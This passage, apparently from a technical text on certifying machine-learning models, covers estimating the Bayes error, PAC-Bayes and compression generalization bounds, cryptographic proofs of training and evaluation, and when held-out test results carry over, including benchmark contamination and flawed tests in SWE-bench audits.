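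Matching the two label sources gives a more encouraging result. Ishida and colleagues collected several labels for each test image in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and grouped the categories into two classes. They estimated the Bayes error at 3.48%. ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, had an error of 3.85% when scored against randomly drawn annotators' answers. If the annotators answered independently, this network was within about half a percentage point of the lowest possible error for that task, and showing this did not require examining any other network.

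### Correcting unreliable probabilities

Soft labels can also come from a doctor's confidence or a language model's score. These numbers are often distorted, and the usual remedy is to calibrate them, so that each score matches how often label 1 occurs among the inputs given that score. Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated scores can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If half of the inputs have label 1 and a program gives every input a score of 0.5, the scores are perfectly calibrated and the estimated Bayes error is 50%, but the true value could be zero.

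Apart from sampling error, calibrated scores never give too low an estimate of the lowest possible error. The average of min(c, 1 − c) for a calibrated score c is the lowest error rate achievable from the score alone, and a predictor that sees the whole input can do at least as well. Any other inaccuracy in the estimate therefore favors the seller, because it makes the delivered network look closer to optimal than it is.

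Ishida and colleagues converted reviewers' average scores at a machine-learning conference into calibrated probabilities of acceptance, and estimated that the Bayes error of predicting acceptance was between 6.8% and 9.6% in each year from 2017 to 2023. The estimate assumes that the decision is random given the average score. If decisions also depend on the text of the reviews, a predictor that uses it could have a lower error.

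Ushio and colleagues give a method with a guarantee when the original scores are distorted but still rank the inputs correctly from least to most likely to have label 1. The buyer sorts the inputs by score, gets one true label for each, and uses *isotonic calibration*, which fits the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best matches those labels. The estimate's error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it by a factor of ten.

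Assuming that the ranking is correct is a strong assumption. A network that has missed a pattern ranks inputs only by the patterns it has found, and a network stuck on the odd-or-even orders gives no useful ranking. So a buyer can't rely on scores from a seller's own network without already believing that it has learned everything relevant.

### Computing the Bayes error of an imitation

Estimators that compare the distributions of the two classes directly usually need on the order of (1/ε)^d examples for inputs with d dimensions, according to *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so these estimators would need far more examples than anyone could collect. The paper instead computes the exact Bayes error of a generative model that imitates the data.

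Their model is a *normalizing flow*, which draws a point from a Gaussian distribution and transforms it into an image with a reversible function. Each category has its own Gaussian, and the Gaussians have the same shape but different centers. A reversible transformation loses no information about the label, so the generated images have the same Bayes error as the Gaussians, and a known numerical method computes that error accurately. The table compares some of the results with the lowest published test errors at the time.

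| Dataset | Estimated Bayes error | Lowest published test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.46% | 0.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3.36% | 3.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.59% | 3.92% |
| EMNIST (62 kinds of handwritten characters) | 16.4% | 24.0% |

On six of the eleven datasets that Theisen and colleagues tested, the estimate is higher than an error some network had already reached. Some of these gaps are small enough to be chance, but on CIFAR-10 the estimate is at least eight times too high. A network with an error of 3.4% would have appeared to be within one percentage point of optimal, although another network's error was more than three points lower. Theisen and colleagues suggest that the flow had too few training images to imitate CIFAR-10 well. They also acknowledge having no obvious way to tell how close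 an imitation's Bayes error is to the real one, so the lower figures in the table could be wrong too.

The imitations are more useful for testing networks, because their Bayes error is known exactly. Theisen and colleagues trained a strong image network on 60,000 generated images at each of several difficulty levels. Its error came close to the Bayes error on easy versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but the gap grew as the task became harder. Good modern training can therefore leave a network's error well above the Bayes error, even with tens of thousands of examples.

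### Testing the estimators themselves

The true Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, so it is hard to tell which estimator is best. *Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding label noise. Replacing a random fraction ρ of two-class labels with coin flips raises the Bayes error from L* to L* + ρ(1/2 − L*). L* is unknown but lies between zero and the lowest published error, which gives a range for the true Bayes error at every noise level. An estimator's score measures how far its results fall outside that range. The best possible score is 0, and random guessing scores 1.

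One study tested seven estimators of the lowest possible error on six image and text datasets. Nearest-neighbour methods did best on lower bounds. The scores on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.03 for a nearest-neighbour method to 0.36 for one that estimates the density of each class. No estimator was best at both lower and upper bounds.

The best lower bounds erred mostly by being too high, which is the dangerous direction for a buyer. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the single-nearest-neighbour bound scored about 0.25, meaning it was on average about six percentage points above the top of the possible range. Renggli and colleagues had already chosen the most favorable settings for each method, including the pretrained network that turned the reviews into numbers.

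Ushio and colleagues applied the same test to calibration methods. Isotonic calibration scored 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.002 on Fashion-MNIST, while beta calibration scored 0.024 and 0.088.

The test is least informative when the best published error is high, because the lowest possible error could then lie anywhere in a wide range. On a set of Yelp reviews, where the best published error was 27.8%, a nearest-neighbour method got a perfect score although it clearly failed to follow the added noise. A buyer considering a network with a 20% loss, and knowing of nothing better, would likewise learn little from the test.

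### No guaranteed rate

Better estimators won't remove the need for assumptions about the distribution. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that no estimator's error shrinks at any guaranteed rate across all distributions. An estimator may converge to the right answer on every distribution, but no sample size lets a buyer who knows nothing about the distribution be confident that the estimate is close.

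The obstacle to estimating the lowest possible error is the one behind Bun and colleagues' lower bound. Suppose labels are set either by a fresh coin flip on every draw, which gives a Bayes error of 50%, or by a single flip for each input, which gives a Bayes error of zero. The two cases look the same until an input repeats. With a billion equally likely inputs, a sample of 3,000 examples has less than a 1% chance of containing a repeat. For any larger sample, a larger set of inputs causes the same problem.

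The lowest possible error is hard to estimate because every possible function is allowed. For a class of VC dimension d, the d/ε² examples that a learner needs are also enough to estimate the lowest error within the class, and for some classes far fewer are enough.

### Estimating a class optimum without learning

For linear functions, estimating the lowest possible error can take less data than learning the best function. Suppose the labels 1 and −1 are equally common, and the d input features are uncorrelated, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For two independent examples (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the average of y₁y₂(x₁·x₂), where x₁·x₂ is the dot product, equals the sum of the squared correlations between each feature and the label. This sum is the share of the label's variation that the best linear function explains.

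The product from a single pair of examples is extremely noisy, but n examples form about n²/2 pairs, and averaging over them brings the typical error down to about √(2d)/n when the features explain little. With d = 1,000,000 features, 28,000 examples give a typical error of about 0.05, whereas fitting the million coefficients takes on the order of a million examples. The buyer can therefore estimate how well the best linear function does without finding the function.

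*Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime* (2018) builds its estimators from products like these, and uses longer chains of examples when features are correlated. For two-class labels, it assumes that the probability of label 1 depends on the input only through one linear score. Without an assumption of this kind, the share of variation explained doesn't determine the loss of the best linear classifier.

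Blum and Hu estimate the lowest error that any union of d intervals (the price bands from earlier) can achieve when each input has one fixed label. Their method needs on the order of log(1/ε)/ε⁶ labels, regardless of d, and a pool of unlabelled inputs that grows with d. At ε = 0.1 this is about 2.3 million labels, ignoring constants. Learning takes about 200 labels per band, so the method saves labels only above about 11,500 bands. *Active Local Learning* (2020) gives a similar result for functions whose outputs on any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The number of labels doesn't depend on L.

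These methods don't carry over to networks in any obvious way. The linear method works on a network's last layer if the earlier layers are fixed. It could show whether a seller trained the last layer well, but not whether different earlier layers would do better. The interval method probably works because the best choice of bands in one price range has little effect on the others, but changing one weight in a network can alter its predictions everywhere.

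The limit L on how fast a function changes also holds for networks with bounded weights, so the loss of the best function within that limit would be a valid lower bound on the loss of the best such network. But if each of ten layers can double distances, L is 1,024, and a function within the limit can switch from 0 to 1 between any two inputs more than about a thousandth apart. Such a function could fit almost any labels on realistic data, so the lower bound would be close to zero.

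Random labels also limit every method of estimating the class optimum, because an estimate accurate to within less than 0.05 would be enough to distinguish the fair coins from the slightly biased ones in Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound. Distinguishing them takes on the order of √d labelled examples. For multi-thresholds, the requirement is the d/log d that Goldwasser and colleagues found.

### If the trainer supplies the labels

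A seller benefits from making the task look hard. Suppose the true Bayes error is 2% and the seller's network has a loss of 20%. If the seller secretly replaces 31% of the labels with coin flips, the Bayes error of the altered data is 17% by Renggli and colleagues' formula. A perfect estimator would return 17%, so the network would seem to be within three percentage points of optimal.

If each input has one fixed label, the buyer can hide a few hundred known labels in the data, as in the earlier protocols, and would almost certainly catch this. When labels are random, comparing the seller's labels with the buyer's own isn't enough to detect it. The two would disagree on about 17–18% of inputs, but an honest seller could produce the same rate on a task with a true Bayes error of 17%. The buyer has to compare two labels that both come from sources it trusts. Here those two labels would disagree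 on less than 4% of inputs.

A more careful seller could base the annotators' votes it reports on its network's mistakes. It could claim an even split on every input the network gets wrong and on an equal number it gets right, and unanimous votes on the rest. The estimated Bayes error would then be exactly 20%, the same as the network's loss, and every mistake would look like chance.

Sellers can also raise the estimate without falsifying a label. They could show annotators blurred images or supply features that leave out useful information, since removing information from the input can raise the Bayes error but not lower it. They could also try many estimators and report the highest figure. Renggli and colleagues' experiments covered 2,376 combinations of dataset, features, method and settings, which gives some idea of how many options a seller has.

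The buyer can still use the seller's votes as the scores in prediction-powered inference, with trusted annotators labelling a random subset twice to supply the correction. This works for photographs or emails, which two people can judge independently. But an order has only one outcome, returned or kept, and the shop could use such outcomes only to check that the seller's probabilities are calibrated.

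## Whether generalization bounds can serve as certificates for a network

A seller usually has far more labelled examples than the buyer, but it has already trained the network on them, so the training error is a poor guide to the network's loss on new orders. A *generalization bound* corrects for this. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, define it as an upper bound on a model's true loss that holds with high probability over the draw of the sample. Most such bounds add to the training error a penalty that grows with how freely the network can adapt to the sample.

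A seller might offer a bound instead of a held-out test because the test uses labels that could otherwise go to training. Suppose a hospital has 500 confirmed cases of a rare disease and holds back 100 of them. It then trains on a fifth less data, and it can show with 95% confidence only that the loss is at most about 12 percentage points above the error rate on those 100. If it computes a bound from the training data, it can use all 500 cases for both training and certification. The buyer also needs no labels of its own. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) hope that a company adapting an open model to its own data could use such a bound to guarantee a minimum accuracy before deployment.

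### Networks with short descriptions

If the seller had fixed the network before drawing n examples, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the probability that the training error is more than η below the loss to e^(−2nη²). But training picks the network after the draw, so a bound has to cover every network that training could have picked. The usual method divides the allowed failure probability δ among all the networks in advance. Network h gets the share δ·P(h), where the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1. Setting e^(−2nη²) equal to that share and solving for η gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every network at once,

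L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

where L̂(h) is the training error. The assignment P is the *prior*.

Any fixed code that writes networks as bit strings gives a prior over networks. If no string is the beginning of another, a network with a C-bit string can have prior probability P(h) = 2^(−C), so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69·C. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, observe that every compression scheme is implicitly a guess about which networks are plausible, because it gives those networks the short strings.

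For a million 8-bit weights and 50,000 orders, the penalty is about 740 percentage points. This makes the bound *vacuous*, or no better than guessing. To cut the penalty to five points, the seller would need 1.1 billion orders or a network it can describe in about 45 bytes. A network with such a short description can't have overfitted much, since memorizing 50,000 random binary labels takes 50,000 bits.

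A seller can reach such sizes by describing only the changes from a fixed starting network. Training moves the weights in a few preset directions, and the seller rounds each movement to one of a few values. The seller must choose the code and the starting network before seeing the sample. Otherwise it could choose a code that gives a one-bit string to whatever network training produced.

### Randomized networks

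*PAC-Bayes* bounds apply the same accounting to a randomized network, which draws its weights afresh from a probability distribution for every prediction. The prior P is now a distribution over weights that the seller fixes before seeing the sample. The *posterior* Q is the distribution it chooses after training, often a bell curve around each trained weight. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far Q has moved from P:

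KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over networks h drawn from Q.

It is zero when the two are identical, and it is large when Q concentrates on networks that P made unlikely. The bound, which Bazinet and colleagues take from David McAllester, holds with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples from D, for every posterior Q at once:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

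Here L(Q) and L̂(Q) are the average loss and training error of networks drawn from Q. If Q always picks the same network h from a finite set, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), and the formula is nearly the same as the one for short descriptions.

Suppose the prior places a bell curve with standard deviation σ around the starting value of each of a million weights. After training, the posterior's curves have the same width, but their centers have moved by 0.1σ. Each weight adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 to the divergence, so the total is 5,000. With 50,000 training orders, a training error of 5% and δ = 0.05, the penalty is √(5,009/100,000), or 22.4 points, so the bound is 27.4%. A sharper version of the theorem gives about 21%. If the weights had moved by 0.5σ, the divergence would be 125,000 and the bound would be vacuous because it would exceed 100%. A test on 50,000 fresh orders with the same 5% error rate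 would give a bound of about 5.5%.

### Bounds for real networks

Classical bounds based on a network's capacity are vacuous even for small networks. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, note that this happens on MNIST's handwritten digits with only 72 units in the first hidden layer. They started from a trained network and adjusted the centers and widths of the distributions over its weights to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound itself. On a two-class version of MNIST, the resulting upper bounds on the randomized network's error rate ranged from 16% to 22%, while its error rate on held-out data was about 3%.

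Zhou and colleagues compressed trained networks by removing most weights and rounding the rest, then tightened the error bound by adding random noise to the remaining weights. Their bound for ImageNet, which has 1,000 image categories, was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for guessing. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi and colleagues shrank the description of an ImageNet network from 358 to 46.3 kilobytes, which lowered the bound to 94.1%. They also lowered the MNIST bound from 46% to 11.55%, using a network of 0.38 kilobytes. These bounds apply only to the compressed networks. A test on as many fresh images as ImageNet has for training, about 1.28 million, would give a bound within about 0.1 percentage points of the observed error rate.

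The bounds are much tighter when the seller trains the prior on part of the data. Bazinet and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with a training method by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021), centering the prior on a network trained on 60% or 70% of the training set. The resulting randomized network had a test error of 11.3% and a bound of 14.0%. But its divergence from the prior was only about 1.6, so further training had hardly changed the network, and the remaining images served almost as a held-out test set.

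Bazinet and colleagues can also bound the loss of the delivered network without compressing it or adding noise. They train a second network, the *surrogate*, whose loss can be certified. Wherever the delivered network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The delivered network's loss is therefore at most the surrogate's loss plus the rate at which they disagree, and unlabelled examples are enough to measure that rate.

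On CIFAR-10, the delivered network had a test error of 5.8%, but the bound obtained with a compressed surrogate was 35.1%. The surrogate's own test error was 15.0%, so the two networks disagreed on at least 9.1% of images, and even unlimited data couldn't have brought the bound below 24%. The tightest result, 17.4%, used a surrogate trained on a random part of the data and certified on the rest, so it relied on a held-out test. If the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had kept their labels, an ordinary test of the delivered network on them would have given a bound of about 6.4%.

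Language models pose an additional difficulty because their loss usually depends on the probability they give the next token (a word or part of one). Lotfi and colleagues extended compression bounds to language models in 2024, but *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that their LLaMA 2 result covers a version with 2-bit weights, not the original. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a loss of 15.62 for random guessing. The bound therefore guarantees a typical probability of about 1 in 29,000 for the correct token, while the model achieved 1 in 165 and guessing achieves 1 in 50,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 6.43 measured and 17.97 for guessing.

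Zhu and colleagues obtained the strongest language-model result by bounding the share of questions a model answers correctly. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with about four billion weights, and used reinforcement learning to train a large *adapter*, a set of changes to the weights. They then trained a tiny adapter to imitate the large one and rounded its numbers to five levels. The penalty depends only on the size of the tiny adapter, because the base model was fixed beforehand. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11 points below the tiny adapter's measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's. With an ordinary adapter on the same model, the bounds were vacuous.

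Their training sets had between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems, and they estimated the training accuracy from 4,096 of these to save computation. If they had held out 4,096 problems instead, their own theorem for data not used in training would have guaranteed an accuracy within about 2.4 points of the measured one. That is less than 1% of even the smallest training set.

| Bound | Network it covers | Guaranteed error rate | Test-set bound from a similar amount of data |
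|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, two-class MNIST | Randomized | 16–22% | About 3% |
| Lotfi and colleagues, MNIST | Compressed | 11.55% | About 0.5 points above the observed error |
| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10, trained prior | Randomized | 14.0% | About 12% |
| Bazinet and colleagues, CIFAR-10, surrogate | As delivered | 17.4–35.1% | About 6.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues, four tasks | Base model with a tiny adapter | 6–11 points above the measured error | About 0.2 points above the measured error |

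Except for Dziugaite and Roy's 3%, the figures in the last column are calculated for fresh labelled examples. A seller would have to keep those examples out of training, so the comparison is unfair to training-data bounds when labels are scarce. The results in the table come from tasks with at least tens of thousands of labels.

### Whether a tight bound can exist

Better mathematics might close these gaps, but two theoretical results limit how far it can. *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) studies bounds that require every network in some set to have a training error close to its loss. It constructs tasks on which a trained network has a tiny loss, yet for a typical training sample there is an equally likely sample that the network gets entirely wrong. In one task the two classes are points on two concentric spheres,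 and moving every training point to the other sphere produces the bad sample. On these tasks, a bound of this type is close to 100%, even if the set contains only the networks that training would produce.

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) replied in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* that uniform convergence can still work for a simpler surrogate, if one separately bounds the difference between the surrogate and the trained network. Bazinet and colleagues use surrogates in the same way. For linear regression on Gaussian data, Koehler and colleagues (2021) showed that it is enough to consider models that fit the sample perfectly and have small weights.

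Gastpar, Nachum, Shafer and Weinberger (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* that, in the overparameterized setting, no bound that depends only on the training sample and the trained network can be close to the true loss for every learning algorithm and every distribution. In this setting, the class could fit many more examples than the sample contains.

Suppose a shop has a million equally likely order records, and the network class can label them in every possible way. A seller trains a network on 50,000 records, and it labels them all correctly. In one version of the shop, the network is also right on every other record, so its loss is zero. In another, a coin flip fixed each record's label, so the network is wrong on about half of the other 950,000 and its loss is about 47.5%. The sample and the network are the same in both versions, so a generalization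 bound computed from them is also the same. If that bound is valid in the coin-flip shop, it is too high by at least about 47.5 points in the other.

Gastpar and colleagues also consider bounds that depend on the learning algorithm. If an algorithm learns certain distributions well, no such bound can be tight for it on all distributions. They stress that other interpretations of their results are possible, and a seller could reply that it needs a tight bound only for its own task. The prior is a guess about which networks are likely, so a bound can be tight where the guess is right and loose elsewhere. The tiny adapters are also outside the overparameterized setting. By the compression formula, Zhu and colleagues' penalties of 7–8 points on three of their tasks correspond to an adapter of about a kilobyte, far too small to memorize more than 400,000 labels.

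Neither result affects a held-out test, because the network doesn't depend on the held-out examples. A dozen fresh orders would almost always be enough to tell the two versions of the shop apart.

### When the seller supplies the bound

A buyer who receives the network, the sample and the prior can recompute the training error and the penalty. But the probability δ in the theorem refers to the random draw of the sample, and in this arrangement the seller controls the sample. PAC verification requires protection against any prover, and a dishonest seller could exploit each of the theorem's assumptions:

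- The sample comes from the buyer's distribution. If the network gets 10,000 of 50,000 orders wrong, the seller could delete those orders and report a training error of zero. It could also relabel them with the network's own predictions.
- The examples are independent. Copying each of 5,000 orders ten times with trivial changes makes n equal to 50,000 in the formula, which cuts the penalty by about two-thirds.
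- The prior doesn't depend on the sample. A seller that secretly centers the prior on its trained weights can reduce the divergence almost to zero. With 50,000 orders, the penalty is then about one percentage point, whatever the true loss is.

An honest seller can also violate the last assumption by accident. If Qwen3.5-4B had already been trained on some of Zhu and colleagues' mathematics problems, a prior centered on it would depend on the sample. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail when the network is used on data that differ from the training data, unless labelled examples from the new setting are available.

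The buyer could compare the seller's sample with its own data, but this identity test takes far too many examples when the records are detailed. If the buyer has labelled examples, it can measure the network's loss directly, without the bound. The bound could still be useful if both sides trust a third party, such as a medical registry. The seller would publish its prior, the registry would then draw the sample, and the buyer would only have to check the arithmetic. But the registry could get a tighter result with less work by holding back 1% of a large sample to test the network.

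### What cryptographic proofs add

A cryptographic *commitment* is a fingerprint that binds the seller to its data and weights without revealing them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, a system in which the provider commits to both and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for any function of the committed data and weights, such as the training error, the size of the penalty or the number of duplicate records. The buyer could therefore check the bound without seeing private orders.

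A commitment prevents the seller from changing the prior later, but it doesn't show that the seller chose the prior before seeing the data. Showing that requires a sample drawn after the commitment by someone other than the seller. As with any proof about a fixed dataset, the buyer still can't tell whether the orders in it are a random sample of its own orders.

A proof of the whole training run also establishes more than the bound requires. The theorem holds regardless of how the seller found the network, which is why Zhu and colleagues could use a large adapter to train a small one and count only the small one in the bound. A proof that the committed network was evaluated correctly on the committed sample would be enough. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) draws the same distinction between proofs that cover every training update and proofs of a single property, such as a model's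 loss on inputs an auditor chose.

The difference in cost is large, as figures in *zkLLMPoT* show:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | Image network | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per training step |
| Kaizen | Image network | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step |
| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| zkLLMPoT | Language models | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds per evaluation |
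| zkLLMPoT | Language model | 13 billion | 131 seconds per evaluation |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps for a network with 10 million weights would take 102 days. The zkLLMPoT times, for one sequence of 512 tokens, are sums of benchmarks for separate operations, not timings of a complete proof. At about 50 seconds per sequence, proving the loss on a training sample of 50,000 sequences would take 29 days on one graphics processor.

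In the zkLLMPoT protocol, the auditor chooses the sequences after the trainer commits to the weights. Proving the results on 740 fresh sequences, enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points, would take about ten hours. This test requires no assumptions about the seller's sample or prior, so a generalization bound adds nothing to the certificate once the seller can prove evaluations on fresh data.

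Spot checks take less computation than proving every step. *OVIG* (2026) requires a deposit from the provider and has a committee replay a random selection of training intervals, which can expose a run that differs from the declared one. The experiments fine-tune 24.9 million of the weights in Qwen3-4B.

These proofs also concern a slightly different network from the delivered one. The zkLLMPoT system proves its results for a copy of the weights rounded to integers. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that existing systems verify a rounded computation and guarantee nothing directly about the exact output. Their own proof system lets both parties compute approximately, accepts outputs very close to the exact result, and almost always rejects outputs far from it. The design is theoretical, and they have not tested it on a network.

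### The best network in the class

If the buyer has no reason to doubt Bazinet and colleagues' bound of 17.4%, it shows that the network's loss, and so the class optimum, is at most 17.4%. Like a confirmed accuracy, the bound gives no lower limit on the class optimum.

The theory behind the bounds can also give a lower limit on loss, because the compression bound covers every network at once and the same argument limits how far a network's loss can be below its training error. Consider all networks with 30-bit descriptions, about a billion of them, and 50,000 honestly drawn orders, which give a penalty of about 1.5 points. If an exhaustive search finds that none of these networks has a training error below 18%, the best of them has a loss of at least 16.5%, and a delivered network with a loss of 20% is within 3.5 points of the best.

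That search is feasible for tiny networks, and the seller could prove the result with Gur and colleagues' protocol. At 45 bytes, the search would have to rule out about 2^356 networks. The lower limit would also apply only to networks that the code can describe briefly, and networks outside that set can be better. On all four of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the large adapter was more accurate than the tiny one they could certify.

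## When a confirmed accuracy carries over to use

A held-out test is usually tighter than a generalization bound, and easier to trust. But its result describes a sample, and an auditor judging a network that someone else trained wants to know how it will do in use. The result carries over only under these conditions:

- Neither the trainer nor the network has seen the test examples.
- The test examples come from the same distribution as the cases the network will meet in use.
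- The labels are correct.
- Passing an example means that the network really did the task.
- The deployed network is the one the auditor tested.

A larger sample doesn't help if one of these fails. It only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

### Questions the network has already seen

Public test sets are hard to keep out of training data. SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test for coding models, has 500 problems, each based on a bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before programmers fixed it, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. A company that trains on public code probably trains on the original fixes too.

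In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a test for this *contamination*. GPT-5 questioned three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about each problem over 15 turns. It had access to the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model graded how much problem-specific detail the answers contained, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't leaked the details itself. All three models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.

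This shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the problem statement didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the parameter.

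Measuring the effect properly requires an experiment with controlled training data. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded benchmark questions, and it then scored about as well as GPT-4. The usual screening method, which searches the training data for word sequences from the test, missed the reworded questions.

If a network has seen 30% of a test and gets all of those questions right, but answers only 60% of new questions correctly, it will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. An auditor who writes 150 new questions of the same kind can measure its accuracy on new questions to within about eight points, which is enough to notice the 12-point gap.

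### Reusing a test set

A secret test set also stops being fresh if the trainer keeps getting scores on it. Suppose an auditor's test set has 10,000 orders whose labels are coin flips, so no network can be more than 50% accurate on new orders. The seller submits 1,000 networks that guess at random, each always giving the same answer to the same order, and learns only their scores. The seller then reverses the answers of every network that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. Each network is now right on about 50.4% of the test orders, and the majority vote is right on about 60% of them, though it is still only 50% accurate on new orders.

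The auditor can limit this by revealing less. Suppose it reports only "fail" until a network passes, and then retires the test set. When the seller builds its twentieth network, it has learned from the test only that the first 19 failed. The test can therefore involve at most 20 networks, and the earlier formula for k networks fixed in advance applies. For a margin of one percentage point and a 5% chance of failure, 20 attempts take about 33,000 orders, compared with 18,400 for one. If the auditor instead reports each score rounded to a whole percentage point, the seller could build a different next network for each of a huge number of possible score histories, and the same argument requires about 460,000 orders.

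In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a compromise for public competitions that reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin.

The cleanest remedy is to draw a new sample after the seller has fixed the network. Couteau and colleagues assume in their protocols that the parties collect the data after training and that nobody changes the model during the process. They acknowledge that fresh, independent samples are very difficult to guarantee in real data collection, and they cite cases in which model owners overfitted to evaluation data.

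### Collecting the test data again

Reusing a test set may do less damage than the coin-flip example suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely following the original procedures. Researchers had been tuning networks on the old sets for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11–14 points on the new ImageNet set. But the networks that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and by a wider margin. If the best networks had led only because they had adapted to the old test images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and his colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder.

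In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a reason for most of the ImageNet drop. Recht's team had tried to match the difficulty of the old images by comparing how often annotators agreed with each image's label. Only a few people judged each image, so some unclear images got high agreement by luck and ended up in the new set. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

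This means the networks are mostly not the cause, but it creates a problem for an auditor. If a detail of how researchers filter photographs can change accuracy by eight points, a description such as "photographs of 1,000 kinds of object" doesn't specify a distribution precisely enough to predict accuracy.

The shop's mix of orders will also change over time. Suppose the network has a loss of 30% on clothes, which make up 60% of orders, and 5% on electronics, which make up the other 40%. Its overall loss is 20%. If clothes make up 90% of orders in December, the overall loss rises to 27.5%, even though the loss on each category is unchanged. If an auditor reports the loss for each category, the shop can calculate this in advance.

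That calculation fails if customers start to behave differently within a category, for example because a competitor has changed its returns policy. The shop can also cause such a change itself. If it stops offering free returns on orders that the network flags, customers will send fewer of them back, and correct predictions will start to look like mistakes. The shop can detect this kind of shift only by collecting new labels. The sequential test described earlier needs a little over 100 orders to distinguish a loss of 20% from one of 30%, so a shop could repeat it every month.

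### Wrong labels and broken tests

If a fraction q of two-class labels is wrong, and these errors are independent of the network's mistakes, a network with a true loss of L has a measured loss of L + q(1 − 2L). With 5% of labels wrong, a network with a true loss of 2% has a measured loss of 6.8%. Label errors can also lower the measured loss. If the warehouse always records late returns as "kept" and the network trained on those records, the network will repeat the error and the check will count it as correct.

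In coding benchmarks, the hidden tests serve as labels. In 2024, OpenAI tried to clean up SWE-bench by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and it kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In 2026, it audited the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they flagged.

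They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected valid fixes. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem statement. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem didn't specify, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote only valid fixes might score as low as 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. At that level, a higher score could easily reflect knowledge of the hidden tests instead of better programming. The audit doesn't show how common flaws are in the other 362 problems, which could include tests that accept wrong fixes. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

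OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, having found contamination there to be rarer and milder. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI reported that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways:

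- AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five software engineers judged each task, forming a view of their own before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%.

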